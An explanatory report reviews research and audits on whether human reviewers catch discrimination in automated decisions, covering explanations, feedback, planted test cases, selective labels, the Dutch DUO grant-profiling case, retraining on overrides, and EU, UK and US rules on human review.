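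People who saw the gendered highlights rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 out of 5, compared with 3.5 among people who saw job-related highlights. They also overrode the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* Without highlights, participants mistook 41% of the women professors for teachers but 22% of the men, a gap of 19.3 points. Gendered highlights cut the gap to 9.7 points, while job-related ones widened it.

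The gap narrowed because people who saw gendered highlights became more likely to call a woman a professor and a man a teacher, whether or not it was true. They mistook fewer women professors for teachers, but more men professors. Their overall judgement was no better, as participants were right 58% of the time with gendered highlights, 57% with job-related ones and 59% with none, and chance could explain those differences.

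This effect also depends on the explanation looking suspicious. People trusted the same biased recommendations more when the highlights were job-related. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that developers can design explanations that conceal the use of protected characteristics.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 online participants predicted whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The researchers took most details from real loans but assigned each applicant a sex, and trained models to be biased against women. Some participants saw the applicant's sex, while others saw the applicant's university, which acted as a proxy for sex because the model marked down women's colleges. In both cases the system approved women at two-thirds the rate of men.

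Some participants also saw a bar chart showing how each input affected the prediction. After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone that the system's selection-rate ratio was below 0.8, a level that US law treats as evidence of discrimination. Of the participants who saw universities, some also learned which ones were linked to women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the statistically significant changes.

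| Change | Sex shown: saw the system as unfair | Sex shown: women's approval relative to men's | University shown: saw the system as unfair | University shown: women's approval relative to men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart alone | More | Fell | No change | Fell |
| Bias disclosed, no chart | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Bias and proxy disclosed, no chart | – | – | More | No change |
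| Bias disclosed, with chart | No change | No change | More | Rose |
| Bias and proxy disclosed, with chart | – | – | More | Rose |
| Chart and disclosure, compared with neither | More | No change | More | No change |

Showing people the charts alone did harm. Those who could see that the system counted being a woman against an applicant recognised this as unfair, but they still approved fewer women than people without a chart did. Some participants seem to have treated the system's weights as facts about the applicants. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". Another knew of the bias but still reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

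When participants had charts and saw universities, disclosing the bias increased women's relative approval rate. Disclosing the proxy as well had the same effect and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. But women's relative approval rate was not significantly better with both charts and disclosure than with neither, so disclosure mainly offset the harm from the charts. Its benefit is also less certain than the charts' harm, because everyone received the disclosure halfway through and practice may have caused some of the change. Participants made fairer decisions than the AI alone in every condition.

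The two experiments had different results when an explanation revealed the use of sex. One possible reason is that a word like "husband" plainly has nothing to do with being a professor, whereas the loan participants could believe that sex predicted repayment. Sex did predict repayment in the researchers' altered data, and participants with charts were more accurate. People may resist an input they consider irrelevant but accept one that seems to work, even when using it is discriminatory.

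Professionals can miss a bad explanation too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with respiratory failure from case notes and chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The AI advice came from both ordinary models and models the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray most influenced the model.

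| AI advice | Change in accuracy, no heatmap | Change in accuracy, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss from biased advice (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little, but they did not come close to removing the harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to reject the advice. Heatmaps may also add little to good advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which AI predictions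 raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding an explanation raised it only to 88.5%, and this further increase could be due to chance.

### Feedback on past decisions

A reviewer who recognises a bias must still come up with a better answer. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, measured these two abilities separately. They asked 1,263 online participants to estimate how many dots were in an image, then showed them an algorithm's estimate and let them revise their own. The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edges and scaled up the result. Most of the dots were in the middle, so its estimates were far too low, much as a system trained on non-representative data can be wrong about people who are rare in that data.

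Participants who were shown the locations of the patches followed the algorithm less, but their answers did not improve. Those who learned the correct number after each of the 16 rounds also followed the algorithm less, and their answers improved. Participants who received both kinds of help did no better than those who received neither. The first version of the paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), concluded that showing the locations made decisions worse. The revised version is more cautious, because much of the apparent harm came from some participants' unreasonably low guesses.

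Feedback may have helped partly because the last correct answer was a good starting point for the next guess. Recruiters would benefit much less from this, since one applicant's performance is a poor guide to another's. But when the algorithm alternated between good and poor estimates from image to image, another 302 participants, who received both the explanation and feedback, followed the good estimates more closely, so people can learn when a system is reliable.

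In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) recommends testing whether reviewers can judge and correct a system's advice, and giving them feedback where possible. The main obstacle is that organisations seldom learn how the people they rejected would have done. Ordinary feedback therefore leaves out wrongful rejections, which are often the mistakes that reviewers checking for discrimination most need to find.

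### Fairness warnings

Organisations could also warn reviewers about a system's bias each time it makes a recommendation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 online participants who decided whether to grant parole. Each participant judged eight candidates without AI help, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias.

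The simulated AI's recommendations were balanced across race, sex and whether the candidate had reoffended, so it was right half the time and favoured no group. The charts showed randomly generated bias levels. The experiment could therefore show whether warnings change people's behaviour, but not whether they help people detect real bias.

For each participant, the researchers calculated the gap in accuracy between Black and white candidates and between men and women. The average gaps fell sharply, but the table's last column shows the average gaps that luck alone would produce if every participant were unbiased and had a 60% chance of being right about each candidate.

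| Condition | Decisions per group | Average gap by race | Average gap by sex | Gap expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4 | 26.6 points | 24.5 points | 27 points |
| With AI | 8 | 16.7 points | 17.2 points | 19 points |
| With AI and warnings | 16 | 11.1 points | 11.0 points | 14 points |

Luck produces a gap because the researchers ignored its direction. A participant who is ten points more accurate about men and another who is ten points more accurate about women both count as having a gap of ten, so random differences do not cancel out. They shrink only as people make more decisions. Daish and colleagues report that, in a simulation before the study, the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect. But the gaps they measured are no larger than luck would produce, so the study is weak evidence that participants were biased at the start, or that the warnings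 made them fairer.

Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without warnings and 56.6% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Their overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. Their ratings of the tool's ease of use fell from 72.8 to 65.2 out of 100. In the European Commission's experiment, telling professionals that an AI used sex and nationality also did not make them follow it less.

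### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Reviewers who form a view before seeing the system's answer may be less likely to anchor on it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach alongside delaying the AI's suggestion and showing it only when people pressed a button. About 200 online participants chose ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Taken together, the three methods led people to follow wrong advice less often than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but people still sometimes followed it. People tended to dislike the methods that worked best, and those who enjoy demanding thought benefited most.

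*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested whether the timing of AI advice affects people's judgements about defendants. Wrong advice reduced participants' accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. This task is closer to the work of a court or welfare agency, but neither study measured whether judging first reduces disparities between groups.

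Having reviewers judge first could even widen a gap between groups. Suppose the system underrates applicants from group B by 8 points and a reviewer underrates them by 12. If the reviewer gives both judgements equal weight, the final score is 10 points too low. If judging first leads the reviewer to cut the system's weight to a quarter, the final score is 11 points too low. The measure helps most when reviewers are fairer than the system or have better information.

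Asking reviewers to make their own judgment before they see the system's also doesn't remove its influence. All the participants in Biermann and colleagues' study guessed before seeing the algorithm's guess, and its advice still strongly affected their revised answers.

The main drawback is the time reviewers need to assess every file fully before they see the score. An employer could limit this to a random tenth of cases. That would not protect the other applicants, but the recorded first judgements would show how much the system changes reviewers' decisions.

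### Training reviewers

Some employers use the implicit association test to try to reduce reviewers' own biases. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, such as a racial group and high status. In the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues, some participants took a five-minute version before choosing candidates and others took it afterwards.

When people took the test first, choices shifted by about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The test's effect differed significantly between high-status and low-status jobs, but no comparison between individual conditions was significant. For high-status jobs, people chose more Black and Hispanic candidates. In the comparison of white and Asian candidates, the shift came mainly from people choosing fewer Asian candidates for low-status jobs. That departs from the pattern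 the researchers were testing but is not obviously fairer to the Asian applicants who wanted those jobs.

Wilson and colleagues also found no significant evidence that the test changed how people responded to the AI's recommendations. The test may have affected participants' own preferences without making them better at resisting biased advice. Participants completed both tasks in one session, so the experiment did not test whether any effect would last until a recruiter next had a vacancy to fill.

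Training in how AI works targets automation bias instead. Wilson and colleagues did not test such training, but they suggest it because people who thought the recommendations were good or important tended to make more biased choices. Chiang and Yin (2022) tested short tutorials in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance on Machine Learning Models*. A tutorial about the specific model people were going to use reduced overreliance among those who were already good at the task, but made no difference to those who were bad at it.

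Even after longer training, professionals can be misled by incorrect AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Doctors whose AI advice included deliberate errors scored about 14 percentage points lower than those who received unaltered advice. Because all the doctors were trained, the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Neither study tested discrimination.

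### Choosing which cases people see

Reviewers could spend more time on each case if they saw fewer of them. A common approach is to let the system decide the cases it is confident about and send the uncertain ones to people. This works badly if the system is confidently wrong about one group.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested models that abstain from uncertain predictions on five image and text datasets. Abstaining improved average accuracy on the remaining cases, but it often widened the accuracy gaps between groups, and accuracy fell for some groups.

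For example, a hypothetical hiring system handles 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and reviewers make the right decision in 85% of the cases they receive.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident cases, which the system decides | 700 | 60 |
| Share of these it gets right | 97% | 60% |
| Uncertain cases, which go to reviewers | 200 | 40 |
| Share of these the system would get right | 70% | 75% |
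| Overall accuracy without reviewers | 91% | 66% |
| Overall accuracy with reviewers | 94% | 70% |

Reviewers improve the results for both groups, but the gap between them hardly changes. The system makes 24 confident mistakes about B's 100 applicants and 21 about A's 900, so an applicant from B is about ten times as likely to be affected by a mistake that no person checks. The reviewers, who see only uncertain cases, would also overestimate the system's accuracy for B, because it is more accurate on B's uncertain cases than on the cases it decides without review.

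Jones and colleagues found that the problem largely disappeared when they first trained models to have similar accuracy across groups. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. Confidence-based routing is therefore safer if engineers reduce the disparity first than if they rely on routing instead. An employer can also send reviewers a random sample of high-confidence cases, though this gives them more work.

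In learning to defer, a more sophisticated method, the system estimates both its own chance of a mistake and the reviewer's, and passes on the cases where the reviewer is likely to do better. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel found that this could improve both accuracy and fairness, even when the reviewer was biased, but they used simulated decision-makers. A real employer would need reliable records of its reviewers' mistakes, and if it judged those mistakes by biased labels, the system would learn to send cases to the wrong people.

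Some systems express uncertainty by giving the reviewer a set of possible answers instead of one. A medical system might offer "pneumonia" for one patient and "pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease" for another. Engineers can adjust the sets so that they contain the right answer equally often for each group, say 90% of the time. But the system may need larger sets for the group it predicts less accurately, and larger sets help the reviewer less.

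*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people were given sets of possible answers. The sets increased disparities in participants' accuracy across groups, and adjusting them to contain the correct answer equally often for each group increased the disparities further. The researchers recommend making the sets similar in size across groups instead, which led to smaller disparities in their experiments.

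### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers may notice different things, but the rule for combining their views matters as much as the extra person. Suppose a second reviewer joins the one in the earlier signal detection example, where 50 recommendations are unfair and 950 are fair. The two have the same ability and make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Unfair recommendations caught | Fair recommendations challenged |
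|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 35 | 95 |
| Either of two can challenge | 46 | 181 |
| Both must agree to challenge | 25 | 10 |

In this example, requiring a second signature for every override lets more discrimination through. An employer that mainly wants to catch unfair rejections should let either reviewer trigger a closer look. Both rules roughly double the reviewing time if each person examines every file.

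The benefit also shrinks when reviewers influence each other or share the same bias. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues compared people who used AI to predict reoffending in groups with people who did so alone. Those in groups were more equally accurate across different groups of defendants, but they also relied on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Discussion may therefore reduce one source of unfairness while strengthening another. An employer can have reviewers record separate judgements before they talk, though the experiment did not test whether this preserves the benefit.

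### Planting test cases

Airports add images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real luggage to keep screeners alert and see what they miss. An employer could similarly add invented files that contain unfair recommendations to reviewers' normal work.

The evidence for this comes from studies of visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, found that people missed far more targets when only 1% or 2% of images contained one than when half did. They could still tell the images apart equally well, but they required more evidence before reporting a target. Short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback helped them keep a lower threshold for reporting targets when targets became rare again.

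Suppose a reviewer handles 20 files a week and 0.5% of the recommendations are unfair, as in the earlier example. Planting one unfair case a week raises that share to about 5% and adds 5% to the workload. This gives the reviewer more reason to stay alert, but the reviewer may also challenge more of the real recommendations that are fair.

Employers can also use planted cases to measure reviewers' performance. If a reviewer catches 35 of 50 in a year, the employer can estimate a catch rate of 70%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The estimate only covers the kinds of unfairness that the employer thought to plant. For example, a file with an obviously irrelevant reason for rejection tests whether reviewers read explanations, but it doesn't test whether they would notice a poor target variable.

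An employer could test its reviewers for bias by planting two equivalent files several weeks apart, with the same score but different names. One pair would prove little because people often judge the same file differently on different days, but a consistent difference across many pairs would be hard to explain by chance. The visual search experiments make planted cases reasonable to try, but they involved objects in images and do not show that the method reduces discrimination in decisions about people.

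## Measuring the effect of review and correcting the system

Planted files show how reviewers handle invented cases, but to find out how reviewers affect real applicants, an organisation has to compare the system's recommendations with the final decisions for each group. It must start keeping the records for this comparison in advance. DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, scored more than 350,000 students for the risk of misuse between 2012 and 2023. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* that unequal treatment of students with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for over ten years.

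### The record of each case

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Recommendation, score, cut-off and system version | To compare decisions before and after review, and to find everyone a faulty version affected |
| Reviewer's independent judgement, if taken first | To measure how far the recommendation changed the reviewer's mind |
| Final decision and who made it | To calculate override rates by group and by reviewer |
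| Reason for the override | To find out which inputs or rules reviewers object to |
| Time spent | To spot files that nobody could have read properly |
| Outcome, such as repayment or job performance | To check decisions against results |
| Protected characteristics, held separately | To compare groups |

To avoid discouraging overrides, an employer can also ask for reasons in a random sample of agreements.

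A separate office can hold the protected characteristics and match them to cases by number, so that reviewers and engineers never see them. DUO had no data on students' origins, so *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), by Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms, relied on the national statistics office, which supplied only totals for groups of more than ten people.

Holstege and colleagues tested a method for organisations that cannot get such data. Their software starts with everyone in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster whose members' results vary most. It then checks on separate data whether the cluster that the system flags most often differs from the rest. At DUO, that cluster contained more vocational students and more students living near their parents, which matched the groups with many non-European students. But the risk profile scored students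 on those characteristics, and the researchers needed the national statistics to link them to migration background.

### An audit of 2,000 cases

In an invented audit, an employer's system and its reviewers have handled 1,000 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the system accepted | 500 | 350 |
| Applicants whom the system rejected | 500 | 650 |
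| Rejections that reviewers reversed | 50 | 26 |
| Acceptances that reviewers reversed | 25 | 28 |
| Applicants finally accepted | 525 | 348 |

The selection-rate ratio fell from 0.70 (350/500) before review to 0.66 (348/525) after it, and the gap in selection rates grew from 15.0 to 17.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the gap is 0.5 to 4.9 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

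The override rates show how it happened. Reviewers reversed 10% of rejections in group A but only 4% in group B, and 5% of acceptances in group A but 8% in group B. The auditor then looks at the five reviewers individually. Each received 400 files at random, half from each group.

| | Four reviewers combined | Fifth reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A's rejections reversed | 28 of 400 | 22 of 100 |
| B's rejections reversed | 25 of 520 | 1 of 130 |
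| A's acceptances reversed | 20 of 400 | 5 of 100 |
| B's acceptances reversed | 20 of 280 | 8 of 70 |
| Ratio before review | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ratio after review | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Chance would almost never produce a difference this large, even for the worst-looking of five reviewers. Random assignment also rules out that the fifth reviewer received better applicants from A. An employer that cannot assign files at random could give every reviewer the same test set. Daish and colleagues describe a way to build one from biased historical records, so that any bias in the answers comes from the reviewers, not the data.

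The auditor concludes that review made the disparity worse and that one reviewer caused nearly all of the increase. The employer should examine that reviewer's files, but replacing the reviewer would only bring the ratio back to 0.70. The other four reviewers did not change the system's disparity, so the engineers still have to explain a gap of 15 points.

### How staff widened the gap at DUO

Students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find students who claimed it while living at home. Its risk profile gave each student a score from 0 to 180 based on age, type of education and distance from the parents' address. In each region, an employee worked down the list in order of score and chose whom to check, often with a home visit.

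Algorithm Audit compared students with a non-European migration background to students of Dutch origin at each stage. The figures are for 2014.

| Stage | How much more likely for non-European students |
|---|---|
| Profile rated the student high-risk | 2.0 times |
| Staff chose the student for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| Staff chose the student, among those rated high-risk | 5.5 times |
| Staff chose the student, among those rated low-risk | 1.8 times |
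| Student had a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

The employees' choices roughly tripled the disparity that the profile had created. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, although it did not investigate the cause. It suggests that the work instructions may be responsible, because they excluded student housing from home visits, for example. An employee who followed such rules could widen the gap without being prejudiced, and retraining that employee would not help.

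According to a document on Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site, an audit without group data had already found that staff chose students living within two kilometres of their parents more often than the students' risk scores would predict. But Algorithm Audit could not say whether this was discriminatory until it had data on migration background.

### Why a low override rate proves little

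*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. This figure, like the similar one for RisCanvi, the system used in Catalan prisons, does not show whether people deferred to the system.

Very different situations can produce an override rate of 5%. The system may be wrong in 5% of cases, with officers correcting every mistake, or it may be wrong in 25% of cases, with officers correcting one mistake in five. Officers could also be overriding only correct recommendations. In the European Commission's experiment, professionals followed a fair and a discriminatory AI equally often, so an employer could not have told from their override rates which of the two it was using.

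Recording officers' judgements in a random sample of cases before they see the system's recommendation helps to show whether they agree with it independently or defer to it. If their first judgements match the recommendation 95% of the time, deference cannot explain the agreement. If only 75% match at first and 95% match afterwards, the recommendation is changing many of their decisions. In either case, finding out whether the officers or the system were right requires some evidence about outcomes.

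### Missing outcomes

An employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where no one learns whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. It also cites research showing that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresents their accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

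*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that an organisation can measure selection rates directly because they do not depend on outcomes. Error rates are harder to measure because the organisation does not see how rejected applicants would have done. Suppose 90% of the people hired from each group in the invented audit do well. An employer that checks only its staff would find no difference between the groups. But it would not know whether all, some or none of the 652 rejected applicants from B would have done well. The share of good applicants from B whom it accepted could be anywhere from 32% to 100%.

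Statisticians can try to fill the gap by giving extra weight to accepted people who resemble the rejected ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for this. Accepted and rejected people with the same records must not differ in ways that affect the outcome, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of acceptance. A reviewer who rejects someone after a bad phone call breaks the first condition if the file does not mention the call. If all reviewers reject everyone with a five-year career gap, they break the second, because no accepted applicant can stand in for those people. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that standard corrections often fail even when reviewers saw nothing beyond the record.

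#### Random acceptance

A lender can learn about the people it rejects by approving a few of them at random. Suppose it lends to 100 rejected applicants from each of two groups, and 70 from group A and 85 from group B repay. The test shows that the system has been too strict with group B, but it also leaves the lender with 45 bad loans. A benefits agency can select people for inspection at random, but a court cannot release dangerous defendants to audit a system.

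DUO did this in 2014 and 2017, and Algorithm Audit's *Kwantitatieve en kwalitatieve analyse CUB-proces* used the results to test the profile's criteria. The samples were too small to show whether misuse was more common in one group than another. DUO's ordinary checks could not show this either, because the agency found more misuse where it looked more often. Suppose 5% of students in each of two groups of 10,000 misuse the grant, and inspectors visit 100 students in one group and 620 in the other. They would find about five cases in the first group and 31 in the second, although the true rates are equal.

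#### Blind re-review

An employer can also ask a panel to reassess a random sample of files without seeing the score, the first decision or the applicant's group. In the invented audit, the panel reads the files of 100 rejected applicants from each group and considers 12 from A and 27 from B good enough to hire. This suggests that the employer wrongly rejected about 57 people from A and 176 from B in total. Together with the results for the people it hired, these estimates suggest that it accepted about 89% of good applicants from A and 64% from B.

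The sample is small, so the 15-point difference between 12% and 27% has a wide confidence interval, about 4 to 26 points. The panel's opinion is also a weaker measure than actual performance. If panel members share the system's prejudice, for instance against the way B's referees write, they will undercount the good applicants from B.

#### Hiding some recommendations

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes showing the AI's recommendation to the decision-maker in a random selection of cases. Researchers can then compare the decisions people make alone with those they make using AI, even where the law requires a person to decide every case.

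The comparison works even though the employer can't observe how rejected applicants would have done. Suppose an employer hides the recommendation for a random half of 4,000 applicants from group B, and reviewers hire 700 people from each half. Of the 700 hired by reviewers who saw the recommendation, 560 do well, compared with 620 of the 700 hired by reviewers who didn't. Both halves began with about the same number of good applicants, whatever that number was, so seeing the recommendation led reviewers to reject about 60 more of them.

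### Turning a pattern into a repair

An override helps one person, and it can help others only if someone with the power to change the system notices that many overrides have the same cause. At DUO, neither court rulings nor appeals led to such a change. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that students won one in four court cases over their grants, but the profile stayed in use until journalists reported in June 2023 that nearly all the students who went to court had a migration background.

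The minister then suspended the profile and told DUO to check only random samples. Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* reports that in October 2024 a court ruled that evidence from a discriminatory checking process was invalid, and that two weeks later the government announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. In *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), Amnesty International called on the government to delete its records of alleged fraud as well, so that other agencies could not use them against the same people.

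An organisation can act on audit results sooner by sending them to a named manager who has the authority to suspend the system. The engineers need the same results, along with the reasons reviewers gave, because patterns in them suggest where to start correcting the system.

| Pattern | Likely fault | First repair to test |
|---|---|---|
| Many people from B just below the cut-off succeed when reviewers accept them | Scores too low for B | Correct the scores or change the cut-off |
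| Mistakes are concentrated among people who were rare in the training data | Non-representative training data | Collect new data |
| The system predicts its target well, but a second measure gives different results for B | Poor target variable | Choose a new target |
| Blind re-review finds many good people from B whom nobody rescued | Reviewers share the system's fault | Check the labels and the reviewers' instructions |
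| The disparity is serious and nobody can explain it | Unknown | Suspend the system |

The organisation should decide in advance what will trigger action, such as a ratio below 0.8 over a set period with enough cases to rule out chance. Otherwise it may reconsider once the fix becomes inconvenient, as UK police chiefs did when a safer face recognition cut-off produced fewer leads. *Perception-Driven Bias Detection in Machine Learning via Crowdsourced Visual Judgment* (2025) proposes automating the response, so that a confirmed report of bias can pause a system's release or start retraining on more balanced data. An automatic pause seems sensible, but automatic retraining is riskier because more balanced data will not correct a poorly chosen target or prejudiced labels.

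#### Testing the repair and reopening old cases

Suppose reviewers in the invented audit often mention reference letters when they overturn the system's rejections of applicants from B. The engineers remove the letters from the inputs and run the new version on the same 2,000 files. It accepts 104 people from B whom the old version rejected. Reviewers had already accepted 20 of them. The employer can identify the other 84 only because it stored the files and version numbers, and it should contact them and offer to reconsider their applications.

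The old files have already influenced the repair, so the engineers also need to test the new version on new applicants, at first without letting it affect decisions. Once it is in use, the auditor has to compare results before and after review again, because reviewers may respond differently to the new recommendations.

One successful test of a repair is not enough if the system keeps learning. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers on systems that recommend products and other items, looking for studies that tested repairs over several rounds of retraining or with live users. They found only 24, six of which measured both fairness and performance.

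Few published accounts describe an organisation that found a pattern of overrides, repaired its system and tested the repair in use. DUO replaced its profile with random checks instead of repairing it. According to Cursor's *State Commission*, a Dutch state commission has since advised the whole government against any data-driven profiling, preferring random samples or checks on everyone. Random selection removes the disparity in who faces a check, but it will usually find less misuse per visit if the profile had any predictive value. It also does not change how investigators make decisions once they arrive.

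### The danger of retraining on overrides

Overrides can be used as training data, since each one appears to identify a mistake and give the correct answer. But if reviewers are prejudiced, a system trained on their overrides will learn the prejudice too.

In the invented audit, reviewers left the selection rates at 52.5% for A and 34.8% for B. Suppose engineers retrain the system on these final decisions and the new version reproduces both rates. If reviewers continue to override at the same rates, the next results will be 54.6% and 34.6%, and the ratio will fall from 0.66 to 0.63. With repeated retraining, each group's rate moves towards the point where the two kinds of override cancel out:

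long-run selection rate = u ÷ (u + v)

where u and v are, as before, the shares of rejections and acceptances that reviewers reverse. For A this is 0.10/0.15, or 67%, and for B it is 0.04/0.12, or 33%. The ratio would end up at 0.50, whatever the original system had recommended.

A real system might amplify its reviewers' bias. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot tested this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second per group and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

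The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a 3% bias added, its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same 3% bias, it classified every group as sad. If labels contain no useful information but 53% of them are "sad", always answering "sad" matches them most often. Reviewers who often disagree about similar applicants, but lean slightly against one group, could produce the same effect in a hiring system.

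The researchers then had 50 new people work with the biased network. On each trial, participants gave their own answer before seeing the network's. They had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with it, but this rose to 56.3% while they worked with it and 61.4% in the last block of trials. People who worked with human partners showed no such change. This is partly because participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person.

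In another experiment, 100 people chose which of six faces most likely belonged to a financial manager. At first, they chose white men 32% of the time. This rose to 38% after they saw AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns showed no such increase.

Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so they observed only one turn of the loop, and they do not know how long the effect on people lasts. Most of the tasks were also unrelated to decisions about applicants. The loop can also benefit an organisation. In a task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm improved people's own judgements by about as much as a biased one distorted them. Participants noticed the biased algorithm's influence less than the accurate one's, so an organisation cannot rely on reviewers to report that a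 system has biased them.

One compromise is to learn from experts' decisions only in cases where they consistently agree. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested this in simulations, combining those decisions with known outcomes. The method always performed best except when the experts shared a bias, since their agreement then makes the wrong label look more reliable.

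It is safer to use overrides to decide which cases to investigate. Engineers can check a sample of them against outcomes or blind re-review, and add only the confirmed corrections to the training data. They also need to check a random sample of agreements, because a bias that the system and its reviewers share produces no overrides.

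## What the law requires, and how review becomes a formality

Laws on automated decisions usually require an organisation to involve a person, but seldom require it to check whether that person prevents any discrimination. The table shows when the main laws call for human review and whether they applied in early December 2026.

| Law | When it calls for human review | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | After a solely automated decision with serious effects, if the person asks | In force |
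| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Whenever someone uses a high-risk system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | After a solely automated decision with serious effects, if the person asks | In force |
| California privacy rules | On appeal, if the business does not let people opt out of automation | From 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Before a dismissal or disciplinary decision that rests mainly on a system's output | From 1 July 2027 |
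| Colorado SB 26-189 | After an unfavourable decision that a system influenced, if the person asks | From 1 January 2027 |

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) calls this the most important version of such a right so far. An organisation can still fully automate a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

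Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation may be able to avoid it by involving an employee. The article applies if a bank's software rejects a loan application by itself, but it may not if an employee reads the software's score and then rejects the application. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score.

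The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply even when a person makes every final decision. They cover high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and welfare. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that reviewers can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since a warning made no clear difference in the European Commission's experiment with HR staff and bankers.

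Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately confirmed it. However, if lawmakers consider this rule disproportionate, EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest.

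Article 10 requires developers to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and state their assumptions about what the data measure. Stating those assumptions could expose a poor target variable, such as medical costs used as a measure of health need, which a reviewer with one patient's file would probably miss.

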